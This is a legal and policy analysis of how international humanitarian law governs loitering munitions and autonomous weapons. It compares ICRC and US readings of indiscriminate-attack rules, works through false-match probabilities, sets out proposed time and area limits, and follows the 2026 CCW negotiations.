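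The ICRC's statement therefore cannot establish what happened in Libya or what happens in Ukraine, and neither can investigators who have only wreckage and video. Wreckage may include a camera, a processor and an antenna, but a munition may carry all three whether or not a person approves its targets. Investigators could answer most of the open questions with a flight log that recorded the selected mode, the time of any approval and the state of the link. But a munition that works as intended is likely to destroy its own copy of the log, and any copy at the control station belongs to the force that launched the munition.

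## Whether an attack over a wide area and a long time is indiscriminate

International humanitarian law sets no general maximum area or duration for an attack. A ten-minute search of a few streets may be unlawful even though a six-hour search over open sea may be lawful.

The hard cases involve munitions that strike without human approval, because lawyers then have to judge a decision that someone made before the weapon found a target.

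### Two meanings of wide-area effects

"Wide area effects" can mean an uncertain point of impact or a large blast, and each raises a different legal question. Suppose a munition searches 50 square kilometres and carries a small warhead that can injure people within 10 metres. The explosion affects about 314 square metres, or roughly one part in 159,000 of the search area. Everyone in that area faces some risk beforehand, but the strike harms only people close to the explosion. When a crew drops a very large bomb on known coordinates, they know where it should land, but the blast may wreck buildings that nobody aimed at.

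When it is uncertain where a weapon will strike, a thermobaric warhead can add the problem of wide damage. It spreads a cloud of fuel and ignites it. The blast lasts longer than that of an ordinary explosive and can travel through rooms and around corners. In a block of flats, a charge light enough for a backpack munition could injure people in rooms that no camera or sensor had shown, although it would not destroy a whole district.

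Governments consider both problems when they review a new weapon. According to *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a SIPRI report that drew on a workshop with 27 legal experts, reviewers look at how far a warhead's effects extend in space and time. They also ask how the weapon delivers the warhead and whether a user can direct it at a particular target.

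### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Under Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, attacks are "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which it divides into three kinds:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, such as firing an artillery shell blindly;
- attacks with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
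- attacks with a weapon or method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

When it is uncertain where a munition will strike, the main question is whether anyone has directed it at a specific objective, whereas with a large blast it is whether the attacker can limit the effects. These questions overlap because the ICRC interprets the rule on effects as covering weapons whose effects the user cannot control "in time or space". A munition with no limit on how long or where it operates might therefore break that rule even if its warhead is tiny.

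Article 51(5) adds two examples of indiscriminate attacks. One is a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. The other is an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An accurate strike on a tank can therefore count as indiscriminate if it is likely to kill too many civilians.

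A weapon may also be indiscriminate by nature, which makes any use of it unlawful. Experts at the SIPRI workshop agreed that this would apply to a weapon that "targets everything that moves". They disagreed about weapons whose software keeps learning after launch. Some thought nobody could assess such a weapon in advance, while others thought learning might make it more reliable if engineers had tested it properly. Several experts said the rule against using a weapon indiscriminately matters more in practice. Using a munition like the Harpy can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.

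Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, including in their choice of weapons and methods. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Bruun and colleagues quote, attackers who cannot see their target because it is far away or because it is night must take "even greater caution". Attacking from a distance therefore requires more care, but the distance does not make the attack unlawful.

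Article 57(2)(b) also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Some states infer from this that a person must be involved in real time. Germany has argued that people need not exercise physical control throughout, and that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself. The ICRC replies that a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the duty. The law may require a crew to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm by letting someone intervene.

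The words "becomes apparent" are hard to apply to munitions without a working link. If nobody can see the search area, a family's arrival there may never become apparent. A crew should not be able to escape the duty by choosing not to look, which is one reason the ICRC wants designers to make monitoring and deactivation possible.

### States outside the Protocol

Most states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, Turkey, Iran, Azerbaijan, India and Pakistan are not. Several of these countries make loitering munitions or have used them in war.

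Customary law, which arises from states' general practice and their acceptance of it as law, binds states to much the same rules as the treaty. In the ICRC's study of custom, Rules 11 to 13 cover indiscriminate attacks, Rule 14 covers proportionality, and Rules 15 to 21 cover precautions, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Azerbaijan's Harop crews in 2020 therefore had to distinguish soldiers from civilians, even though Azerbaijan had never joined the treaty.

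*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) states that the United States does not regard Article 36 of the Protocol, on the legal review of new weapons, as customary law, although the US carries out such reviews. The US accepts duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and its disagreement with the ICRC over autonomous weapons is mostly about how to apply them.

### One object or a class of objects

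The Protocol defines a military objective, but according to Bruun and colleagues, the commentaries do not explain what "specific" adds. Lawyers have traditionally taken a specific military objective to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target. That meaning suits a gunner or pilot who picks a target, but not a crew that launches a munition to look for one.

The workshop's experts disagreed about what counts as a "specific" objective for an autonomous weapon. Some thought that it could be a class of objects or a particular group of targets. On this view, a crew that sends a munition to find tanks of one type in one valley has directed it at a specific objective. Others cited the rule against treating several separate objectives as one, and argued that the law might forbid a weapon programmed to attack several distinct targets on the same mission. All agreed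 that a goal or a mission is not a specific objective, so "weakening the enemy's air defences" would not qualify.

The argument from that rule is limited. The rule concerns bombardment in towns and similar places, so it has little to do with ships on the open sea. It is mainly meant to stop commanders from shelling a whole district because several military buildings stand in it. A munition that flies over the district and hits one truck does not damage the streets it passed over.

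The one-object reading would also prohibit weapons that few people consider indiscriminate. The crew of a warship may set its guns to shoot automatically at incoming missiles without knowing which missile will come, or whether any will. If the law required the crew to identify the missile beforehand, automatic missile defence would be unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

But the class reading is too loose without a further condition, because "vehicles" is also a class, and it includes civilian ones. Under the ICRC's condition, users must ensure when they activate the weapon that whatever triggers a strike, anywhere in the area and at any time during the operation, will be a military objective at that moment. They must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

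The United States offers the best-developed opposing reading, and still maintained in 2024 that existing law provides the framework for these weapons. Its 2019 paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* explains how a commander could lawfully use a weapon to strike targets that nobody knew of when the commander activated it. The commander may intend to attack "potential military objectives" if the weapon is reliable enough to direct force only at them. The paper compares this to laying anti-tank mines, which a soldier may do lawfully without having a particular tank in mind.

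The same paper also argues that an area can itself be a military objective, and that a commander could use an autonomous weapon against it to keep enemy forces out. This makes sense for a narrow mountain pass that the enemy needs to cross. The argument would be much harder to defend for 400 square kilometres of farmland, because the commander would have to show that the whole area contributed to the enemy's military action.

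### When the attack begins

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a particular person or object as a separate attack. Each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, which means putting it in a state where it can select and strike targets without further human intervention. If a crew flies a munition manually to the search area and then changes it to autonomous mode, the attack begins when the crew makes the change. The ICRC left this passage unchanged when it reissued the paper in 2026.

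The ICRC's main reason is that only humans can make the legal assessment, and with an autonomous weapon they can make it only before activation. It also cites mine law, which imposes several duties when someone lays a mine. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ.

The United States noted in 2019 that the rules govern "attacks", not the firing or activation of a weapon. A single firing may be only part of an attack, and activating a weapon may not be an attack. This argument is persuasive for an active protection system, a device on a tank that shoots down incoming projectiles. A crew may leave the system on for a week without it ever firing, and it would be odd to call that a week-long attack. The argument is less persuasive for a loitering munition, which a crew usually launches to destroy something.

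Even if the attack begins only when the software selects a radar, the crew must take precautions when they decide to launch the munition. Article 57 applies to people who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and planning comes before the attack.

The starting point matters more for the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. If the attack begins at launch, the crew must be ready to call it off throughout a six-hour search, but if it begins at target selection, that duty applies for only a few seconds. Even in that case, the crew could not ignore news during the search that civilians had entered the area, because a separate duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies to all military operations.

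The UN's group of governmental experts on these weapons heard the argument that human judgement must come close in time to the attack (CCW GGE, 2019). This argument also depends on when the attack is considered to begin. If it begins at launch, a judgement made at launch is always close to it, even when the strike comes six hours later. If the concern is outdated knowledge, the relevant interval is therefore from the judgement to the strike.

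It can also be unclear whether several strikes count as one attack. Suppose a crew launches 12 loitering munitions on a single order. On the ICRC's reading, these are up to 12 attacks, and although the crew may assess them together, its reasons must hold for each one. On the US reading, the 12 launches could be parts of one attack.

What counts as one attack affects how a commander weighs civilian deaths. The ICRC lists ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, that assess military advantage for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together. If a force sends loitering munitions against several radars in one air-defence system, it may weigh the harm from each strike against the value of breaking the system. If it sends them against unrelated trucks, it must justify the harm from each strike separately. The ICRC adds that an attack as a whole must be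 a finite event with defined limits, so a commander cannot describe a month of launches as one attack.

On either reading, one launch decision can therefore cover hours of flight and several strikes, but the conditions differ. The ICRC requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. The United States instead asks whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The facts it lists as relevant include the civilians present while the weapon operates, how well the weapon selects targets, how many military objectives are in the area, and how effective the precautions are.

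In practice the readings are closer than this wording suggests. The ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty", so a freak accident would not make a launch unlawful. The US requires "sufficient reliability" before a commander can rely on the weapon to distinguish targets. According to Bruun and colleagues, states generally agree that the law does not require absolute certainty. However, the law sets no maximum failure rate.

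The most important difference between the ICRC and US positions is how they treat mistaken targets. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, whatever the military advantage. The US treats the weapon's performance in selecting targets as one of the facts that help a commander estimate civilian losses. This suggests that, once a weapon is reliable enough, a commander may weigh the remaining risk of a wrong target against the military advantage. Neither document binds other states.

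### Six hours over open sea

Suppose a crew launches an anti-radar munition in autonomous mode to search 2,500 square kilometres of open sea for six hours. The munition has a small warhead, and its target profile matches a radar that only the enemy's frigates carry.

Under Article 49(3), the Protocol's rules on attacks apply to war at sea only where it may affect civilians on land, and to attacks from the sea or air on targets on land. A fight between warships far from the coast comes mainly under the customary law of naval warfare, though Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of naval law that experts completed in 1994, contains a similar prohibition on indiscriminate attacks and duty to cancel or suspend attacks. If the munition were searching for a radar on the coast, the Protocol's rules would apply in full to states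 party to it.

On the ICRC's approach, the crew must judge whether the attack is indiscriminate over the full six hours. In that time, a container ship travelling at 40 kilometres per hour could reach the search area from 240 kilometres away. Because its radar does not match the profile, its arrival would matter only if it came close enough to a frigate for the warhead to harm the container ship's crew, and ships on the open sea rarely sail that close together. The enemy frigates, as warships, are military by nature, and the people on board are nearly all combatants.

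The launch would therefore probably be lawful on the ICRC's reading. It would also be lawful on the US reading, because the crew intends to hit only potential military objectives and can expect almost no civilian harm. The US lists notices to mariners, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms among feasible precautions.

Only the one-object reading would clearly prohibit the launch, and only if several enemy frigates might be in the area. If reliable intelligence showed that only one enemy frigate was there, the class would have only one member, so the crew would in effect have chosen that ship.

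The crew would still have to consider deception, such as an enemy putting a transmitter on a fishing boat to draw the munition away. The ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon would react to such tricks, so a crew with reason to expect a decoy could not rely on the signal alone.

### One hour in a town

Suppose a crew sends a munition to search 4 square kilometres of a town for one hour. Its target profile is the shape of a truck model that both the enemy's army and local companies use.

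Multiplying area by time gives 4 square-kilometre-hours, compared with 15,000 for the search at sea. Yet this launch would be unlawful on the ICRC's reading, because the crew can expect civilian trucks to trigger the weapon. In a very similar example, the ICRC warns that a weapon meant to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Even a truck that the weapon matches correctly might not be a lawful target. A civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective only while they are using it, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object that normally serves civilians is civilian.

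The US reading would very likely lead to the same result. The United States says that an operator should not act at once on a machine's assessment if the machine often mistakes civilian objects for military ones, the context contradicts the assessment, and there is no need for a rapid decision. A crew would then struggle to justify letting the munition act on the same assessment by itself. The earlier calculation of false matches supports this conclusion, since a munition over a town may pass hundreds of civilian vehicles within minutes.

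The readings lead to different conclusions if the munition searches for tanks and its software very rarely makes mistakes, so that the main danger is to people near the tank. Suppose the town contains one tank, which is equally likely to be in any of ten streets. A strike would harm no civilians in nine of the streets but would kill 20 people in a shelter in the tenth, so the expected toll is two deaths. Suppose also that the tank is valuable enough to justify two civilian deaths but not 20.

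The ICRC's reading would prohibit the launch, because one of the possible strikes would be disproportionate. The US reading might allow it, if expected harm means the average over all the places where the tank could be. American officials have not endorsed this calculation, but their emphasis on the expected loss is compatible with it.

The disagreement largely disappears if the commander knows where the shelter is. The US also requires feasible precautions, and the commander would lose little by leaving that one street out of the search area. The launch could then be lawful under both readings. The disagreement remains if the commander knows that people are sheltering somewhere in the town but not in which street. This is more likely in a longer search, because people move.

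### The facts that decide

Area and time matter in law because a wider area and a longer time include more objects and events that could make a strike unlawful. The table shows that changing one fact in either example can change the result.

| Changed fact | On the ICRC's reading | On the US reading |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral country's frigate with the same radar is likely to enter the sea area after four hours | Unlawful unless the search ends before it can arrive | The crew must account for the risk and take feasible precautions, such as an earlier cut-off |
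| The sea area includes a harbour where the enemy has put the same radar on an occupied block of flats | Unlawful if a strike on that radar would cause excessive harm | The expected deaths count against the advantage of the whole operation |
| Everyone but enemy soldiers has left the town, and barriers keep civilians out | Possibly lawful, if every matching truck will be in military use | Probably lawful if the weapon is reliable |
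| The crew does not know what else could trigger the sensor | Indiscriminate | Hard to justify, since the crew cannot judge the weapon's reliability |
| An operator studies each truck on live video and approves the strike | The rules apply to the truck the operator chose | The rules apply to the truck the operator chose |

Lawyers have to judge a launch on what the crew knew or could reasonably have found out at the time, so a strike on a civilian truck does not by itself prove that the attack was indiscriminate. Bruun and colleagues report that states appear to agree that an unintended strike is not a violation if nobody foresaw the error and the attackers took proper care, though states have not settled how much care that is. But on the ICRC's reading, a crew that launches a munition without knowing what might trigger it has carried out an indiscriminate attack, even if the munition happens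 to hit a tank.

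## Limits on time and area

Both readings of the law leave the crew to judge how long and how widely a munition may search. Governments could limit that discretion beforehand by capping the search time, the search area or the number of strikes. Caps would matter most for munitions that strike without human approval. When a Harop operator picks a target on video, the operator already judges the strike, so a cap would only be a second safeguard.

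### How each limit would work

Suppose a crew may let a munition search for an enemy column for 15 minutes. After that, the munition must stop selecting targets unless a person renews the search. Renewing the search doesn't approve any particular target, but the person should first check whether the reasons for the launch still hold, since civilians may have entered the area or the column may have surrendered. A lack of reply must count as a refusal, because otherwise a broken radio link would extend the search.

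The rule must also define when the time limit starts. If it starts at launch, a munition that needs half an hour to reach its search area will run out of time on the way. If it starts when the munition begins to search, the crew's information about the area may already be hours old. The most useful starting point is the last time someone checked the area. The limit also needs to cover the strike itself, or a munition that locks on in the last second could hit its target well after time has run out.

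The crew sets a bounded search area by loading its boundary as a set of coordinates. The software has to check the target's position as well as the aircraft's, because a camera can see past the boundary and a munition can chase a vehicle across it. The crew should also leave a margin for navigation error. If the munition may misjudge its position by 200 metres, the boundary should lie at least 200 metres inside the ground that the crew has checked.

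A time limit partly protects against navigation failures. A munition that has its position wrong and flies at 100 kilometres per hour can stray at most 25 kilometres in 15 minutes, but up to 900 kilometres in nine hours.

A cap on strikes matters for reusable drones and for crews that launch several munitions, but it changes little for a single loitering munition, which destroys itself in its first attack. A crew with 12 munitions and a cap of three could launch only three, or launch all 12 and have the rest stop after the third strike. Launching all 12 requires a link between the munitions, and jamming could leave nine of them searching after the crew has reached the cap.

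The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent for a numerical cap. As the ICRC notes, it exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

Planners can keep autonomous munitions away from civilians in two ways. They can mark towns, main roads and hospitals as excluded zones, or they can use the munitions only where barriers, evacuation or open sea keep civilians out. The second rule is much stricter, because it also protects civilians whose location isn't on a map, such as a family that has started sleeping in a barn outside a town.

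Automatic shutdown enforces the other limits when nobody can contact the munition. The munition may land, disarm its warhead or destroy itself, and it must be able to do so without a radio link. Designers can add an independent backup, such as a battery that runs down and leaves the fuse without power.

### The worked example with limits

In the earlier example, a munition passed 100 civilian vehicles in an hour, with a 1% chance of a false match on each, and the chance of at least one false match was 63%. A 15-minute search takes it past 25 vehicles:

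1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

If the munition searches for the full hour over an area with a tenth of the civilian vehicles, it passes ten:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

With both limits, the chance is about 2.5%.

The time limit reduces the risk of a false match only if the search ends when the limit expires or the operator looks at new information before renewing it. If the operator renews the search three times without looking at new information, the chance of avoiding a false match in all four quarter-hours is 0.78⁴, or about 0.37, so the risk over the hour is again 63%.

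A crew could also comply by replacing one long flight with four short ones. If four munitions each search a different quarter of the ground for 15 minutes, the chance of at least one false match is still 63%, but the expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.63 to 0.89. This is because a single munition is destroyed in its first strike, while three others remain after the first of four strikes wrongly, and each of them could also hit a wrong target. A time limit on each munition therefore needs to be combined with a cap on how many the crew launches.

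Shrinking the search area may reduce the risk less than expected. If the munition spends the whole hour over 12.5 square kilometres, it scans the same 25 vehicles four times. The risk is then between 22%, if repeat scans of a vehicle add no risk, and 63%, if every scan carries a separate risk.

Excluding a town can reduce the risk much more. Suppose that one of the 50 square kilometres on the munition's route is a town with 100 civilian vehicles, while the other 49 have two each. The munition passes 198 vehicles and has an 86% chance of a false match. If the crew excludes the town, the munition covers 2% less ground but passes about half as many vehicles, and the risk falls to 63%.

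These figures leave out the targets the crew wants to hit. The next table uses the earlier assumption that the munition makes an average of one false match and recognises an average of one genuine target per hour. It strikes whichever it finds first.

| Search | Chance of striking a civilian vehicle | Chance of striking a genuine target |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 43% | 43% |
| 15 minutes | 20% | 20% |
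| One hour, with a tenth of the civilian vehicles | 6% | 61% |

Shortening the search reduces wrong and correct strikes by the same proportion, so half of all strikes still hit civilian vehicles. Searching where there are fewer civilians leads to fewer wrong strikes and more correct ones, because the munition is less likely to be used up on a civilian vehicle. On these assumptions, the choice of place does more good than the choice of duration. The main benefit of a short search, which the calculation does not include, is that the crew's estimate of how many civilians are present has less time to become wrong.

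### Three sets of proposals

The ICRC wants a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of each operation and confine use to situations without civilians. The ICRC doesn't propose specific limits in minutes or square kilometres.

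Bode and Watts (2023) also call for binding rules on duration and area. They would keep loitering munitions that function as autonomous weapons out of populated areas, and they oppose putting machine learning and other unpredictable software into the munitions' targeting functions. They also want a person to assess each strike, so limits on time and area would support the operator's judgement, for instance by reducing how much the scene can change between launch and approval. The ICRC's limits would need to achieve more, because they would also govern weapons whose individual strikes nobody approves.

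The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, 3000.09, also has a clause on time and area. The 2012 version required weapons to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. The January 2023 revision added geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints to the limits at which a weapon must stop or seek human input. The update ordered in June 2026 may have changed this wording.

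| Question | ICRC | Bode and Watts | US directive, 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the time and area? | States by treaty, with users applying the limits | States by binding rules | The commander and operator |
| Is there a maximum number? | No | No | No |
| May the weapon operate among civilians? | No | Not in populated areas, if it functions autonomously | No general exclusion |
| What happens at the limit? | A person deactivates it, or it disables or destroys itself | A person assesses each strike throughout | It stops or gets operator input |

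The American clause protects against a weapon that exceeds its orders, but not against orders that are too broad. If a commander intends a munition to search 400 square kilometres for six hours, a munition that does so complies with the clause, though the commander must still follow the law of war. The ICRC's limits would restrict what the commander may intend, but without numbers, states could disagree about whether six hours was too long.

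### Precedents in mine law

In 1907, states first put a time limit on a weapon that waits for its target. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII, adopted that year, allows a belligerent to lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

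The hour starts when human control ends, which corresponds closely to a munition losing its link. The torpedo rule also has an obvious counterpart, that a munition should not remain dangerous if it fails to find its target. But the one-hour limit does not suit munitions, because they travel much faster than drifting mines. In a current of 4 kilometres per hour, a mine drifts 4 kilometres in an hour, a distance that a munition flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers in less than two and a half minutes.

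Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby traps under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has more exact rules for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery, rocket or aircraft. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup feature must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works after 120 days.

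If a force scatters 1,000 such mines, up to 100 may remain live after a month, but at most one after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup has to work on 99% of the mines in which the first fails, because 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Governments could write a similar rule for munitions that sets one maximum failure rate for a primary shutdown and another for a backup.

The Protocol sets a fixed period for one type of scattered mine and a purpose-based standard for the others, chiefly anti-vehicle mines. To the extent feasible, these other mines must have mechanisms that stop them working as mines once they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were laid. The ICRC asks for almost the same thing for autonomous weapons that a user cannot monitor and deactivate.

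Mine law also gives reason to be cautious about relying on limits. The Protocol let states postpone the self-destruction requirements for up to nine years. In 1997, a year after its adoption, other states concluded a treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they judged restrictions insufficient to protect civilians. That history supports the ICRC's separate proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It is weaker evidence against time limits for weapons aimed at radars or warships, since anti-vehicle mines remain legal under restrictions.

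### Fixed numbers or limits for each operation

A fixed maximum is easy to teach and to design for. A commander under pressure cannot raise it from 15 minutes to three hours, and an engineer can test whether the munition stays within it. But it is hard to find one number that suits different places.

In the worked example, the chance of a false match reaches 5%, a level used here only for comparison, after about five civilian vehicles. The munition passes five vehicles in about three minutes over countryside with two per square kilometre, and in less than four seconds over a town with 100 per square kilometre. Over open sea with one civilian vessel per 100 square kilometres, it takes about ten hours to pass five vessels, assuming the same error rate applies to them. A limit loose enough for the weapon to be useful at sea would therefore not protect anyone in the town.

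A commander can set a time limit for each operation based on how quickly civilians could reach the search area. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has found no civilians in the search area or in a 10-kilometre belt around it. Someone walking at 5 kilometres per hour would need two hours to cross the belt, while a car at 50 kilometres per hour would need 12 minutes. The commander should therefore allow less than 12 minutes if a road runs through the belt, though two hours might be defensible if cars cannot cross the ground.

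This method is weak because it depends on the people the limit is supposed to restrain. A commander who wants a longer search can justify one by assuming the road will be emptier. Superiors may find it hard to object, since each operation differs from the last.

The two methods can work together. A treaty or national policy could set a maximum time for each type of environment and require the commander to choose a shorter one when circumstances require it. The commander would have to record the chosen time and the reason for it, the boundary, and the last observation of the area. Crews might treat the maximum as the default, but a lawyer or investigator could at least test the written reason. Excluding the weapons from towns would be much better than setting even a very short maximum there.

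### Verification, software and cost

Sceptics can point out that a time limit is not visible on a munition, so arms-control inspectors cannot check it from photographs as they can the number of missile launchers. The limit is a line in a settings file, and a crew could change it from 15 minutes to six hours between an inspection and a launch.

Supporters of limits can answer that many rules of war work without inspections. States carry them out through design standards, training, legal reviews and investigations. A control station could log the boundary, the time limit and each renewal in a form that the crew cannot alter. Some breaches would also leave physical traces. A wreck may lie far beyond the declared area, and a battery that lasts 20 minutes cannot support a six-hour search. This reply is stronger for careless use than for deliberate cheating, because the force that broke the rule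 usually holds the log. States are also reluctant to share their software. At the UN expert group's last session in September 2026, Turkey insisted that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

A software update might remove the limit, or leave it in place but make the recognition software less accurate. If the error rate in the example doubled to 2%, the chance of a false match in 15 minutes would rise from 22% to about 40%. A limit that a commander had chosen sensibly before the update could then be far too generous.

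Engineers can put the cut-off in a separate circuit that updates to the targeting software cannot alter. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again when a modification changes its function or effects, including when machine learning causes the change. A new review takes time, and a force at war may update its software every week. Short time limits are still useful because they restrict how long an undetected fault can cause harm, although they cannot prevent a wrong strike in the first minute.

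The military objection is the strongest of these, and the earlier table gives it some support. A search that ends sooner finds fewer targets. The loss could be greater against air defences, since a radar crew that knew of a 15-minute limit might keep its radar off for 16 minutes. A jammer would add to the loss by preventing the operator from renewing the search.

Part of the reply is that a munition achieves something by keeping a radar silent, because a silent radar cannot guide missiles. Forces can also keep their limits secret, vary them, or launch munitions closer to the search area to shorten transit. Where a link works, renewal lets the munition use its full endurance. Most importantly, long searches are easiest to justify at sea and in other empty places, where the limit can be generous. The limits mainly restrict searches near civilians, which they are meant to prevent. They are a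 real constraint on an army fighting in a town, which may have to send a munition with a live operator, accept a shorter reach or leave some targets alone.

### The UN text of September 2026

A group of governmental experts (GGE) under the CCW spent three years drafting "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, 2025) contains several of the limits discussed above. Under this draft, states should make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Another clause would limit operation "to a defined perimeter" and to military objects, and a third calls for timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism.

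The draft gave no figures and had no rule on renewed human approval. Its clauses used "should" where a treaty would normally use "shall". A state could have satisfied the clause on duration with almost any limit if it could argue that the effects remained foreseeable.

The group adopted a revised version by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made changes until the last days, so the December wording cannot be treated as the adopted text. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, he said that paragraph 37, which apparently held the measures for human control, was "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group had already said in that report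 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

Some limit on duration and scope probably survived in the final version. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list such limits among the material removed. It lists references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The loss of "predictability" and "reliability" directly affects limits on time and area, because a commander needs both to work out how long a search may safely last.

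The chair also dropped a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations.

Another late dispute concerned which weapons the elements cover. On 4 September, in the session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair stated the group's understanding that coverage depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. A munition that can operate either with human approval or autonomously therefore appears to be covered, even if its maker sells it mainly for use with an operator. He added that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. A class of objects from which the weapon chooses is not such a group, so a weapon that works this way is still covered. This helps define the weapons,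 but it doesn't settle whether attacking a class of objects is lawful.

Before that session, the ICRC (2026) had urged delegates to keep the existing elements and add two rules: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a limit on other targets to objectives that are military by nature. Both additions would make time limits less important, because a radar or warship is much less likely than a truck to change its legal status during a search.

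### What the main states wanted

States agreed on the report but had different aims. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, said the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

Other delegations set out their positions a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records Russia's view that there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose the form and method of that control. On that view, a treaty should not limit how long a commander may let a munition search.

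Austria wanted the review conference to authorise treaty negotiations and warned that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing. It regretted that a few delegations had proposed "many partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Britain called for a new mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus. China said it supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW and expected a mandate that all sides could accept. Neither Britain nor China committed itself to a binding treaty at that meeting.

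By early September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. But the CCW works by consensus, so one party's objection can block a decision.

In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In a statement reported by Anews, the ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly normally votes on such texts in December, and its resolutions do not bind states to negotiate. Backing the resolution also does not necessarily mean supporting any particular limit on time or area.

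### The outcome of 21 November 2026

Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the review conference. The proposal failed. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

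On 21 November, the parties gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument. The group may recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol to the CCW. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

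Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both assessments, reported by Anews, fit the result, because the states opposed to binding rules accepted work on an instrument but kept all their power to block a treaty.

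The conference president said that the new work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law can prohibit and which weapons states can regulate instead. Limits on time and area apply mainly to the weapons that states can regulate. The experts have until 2028 to decide whether those limits should be numerical and whether they should be binding on states.
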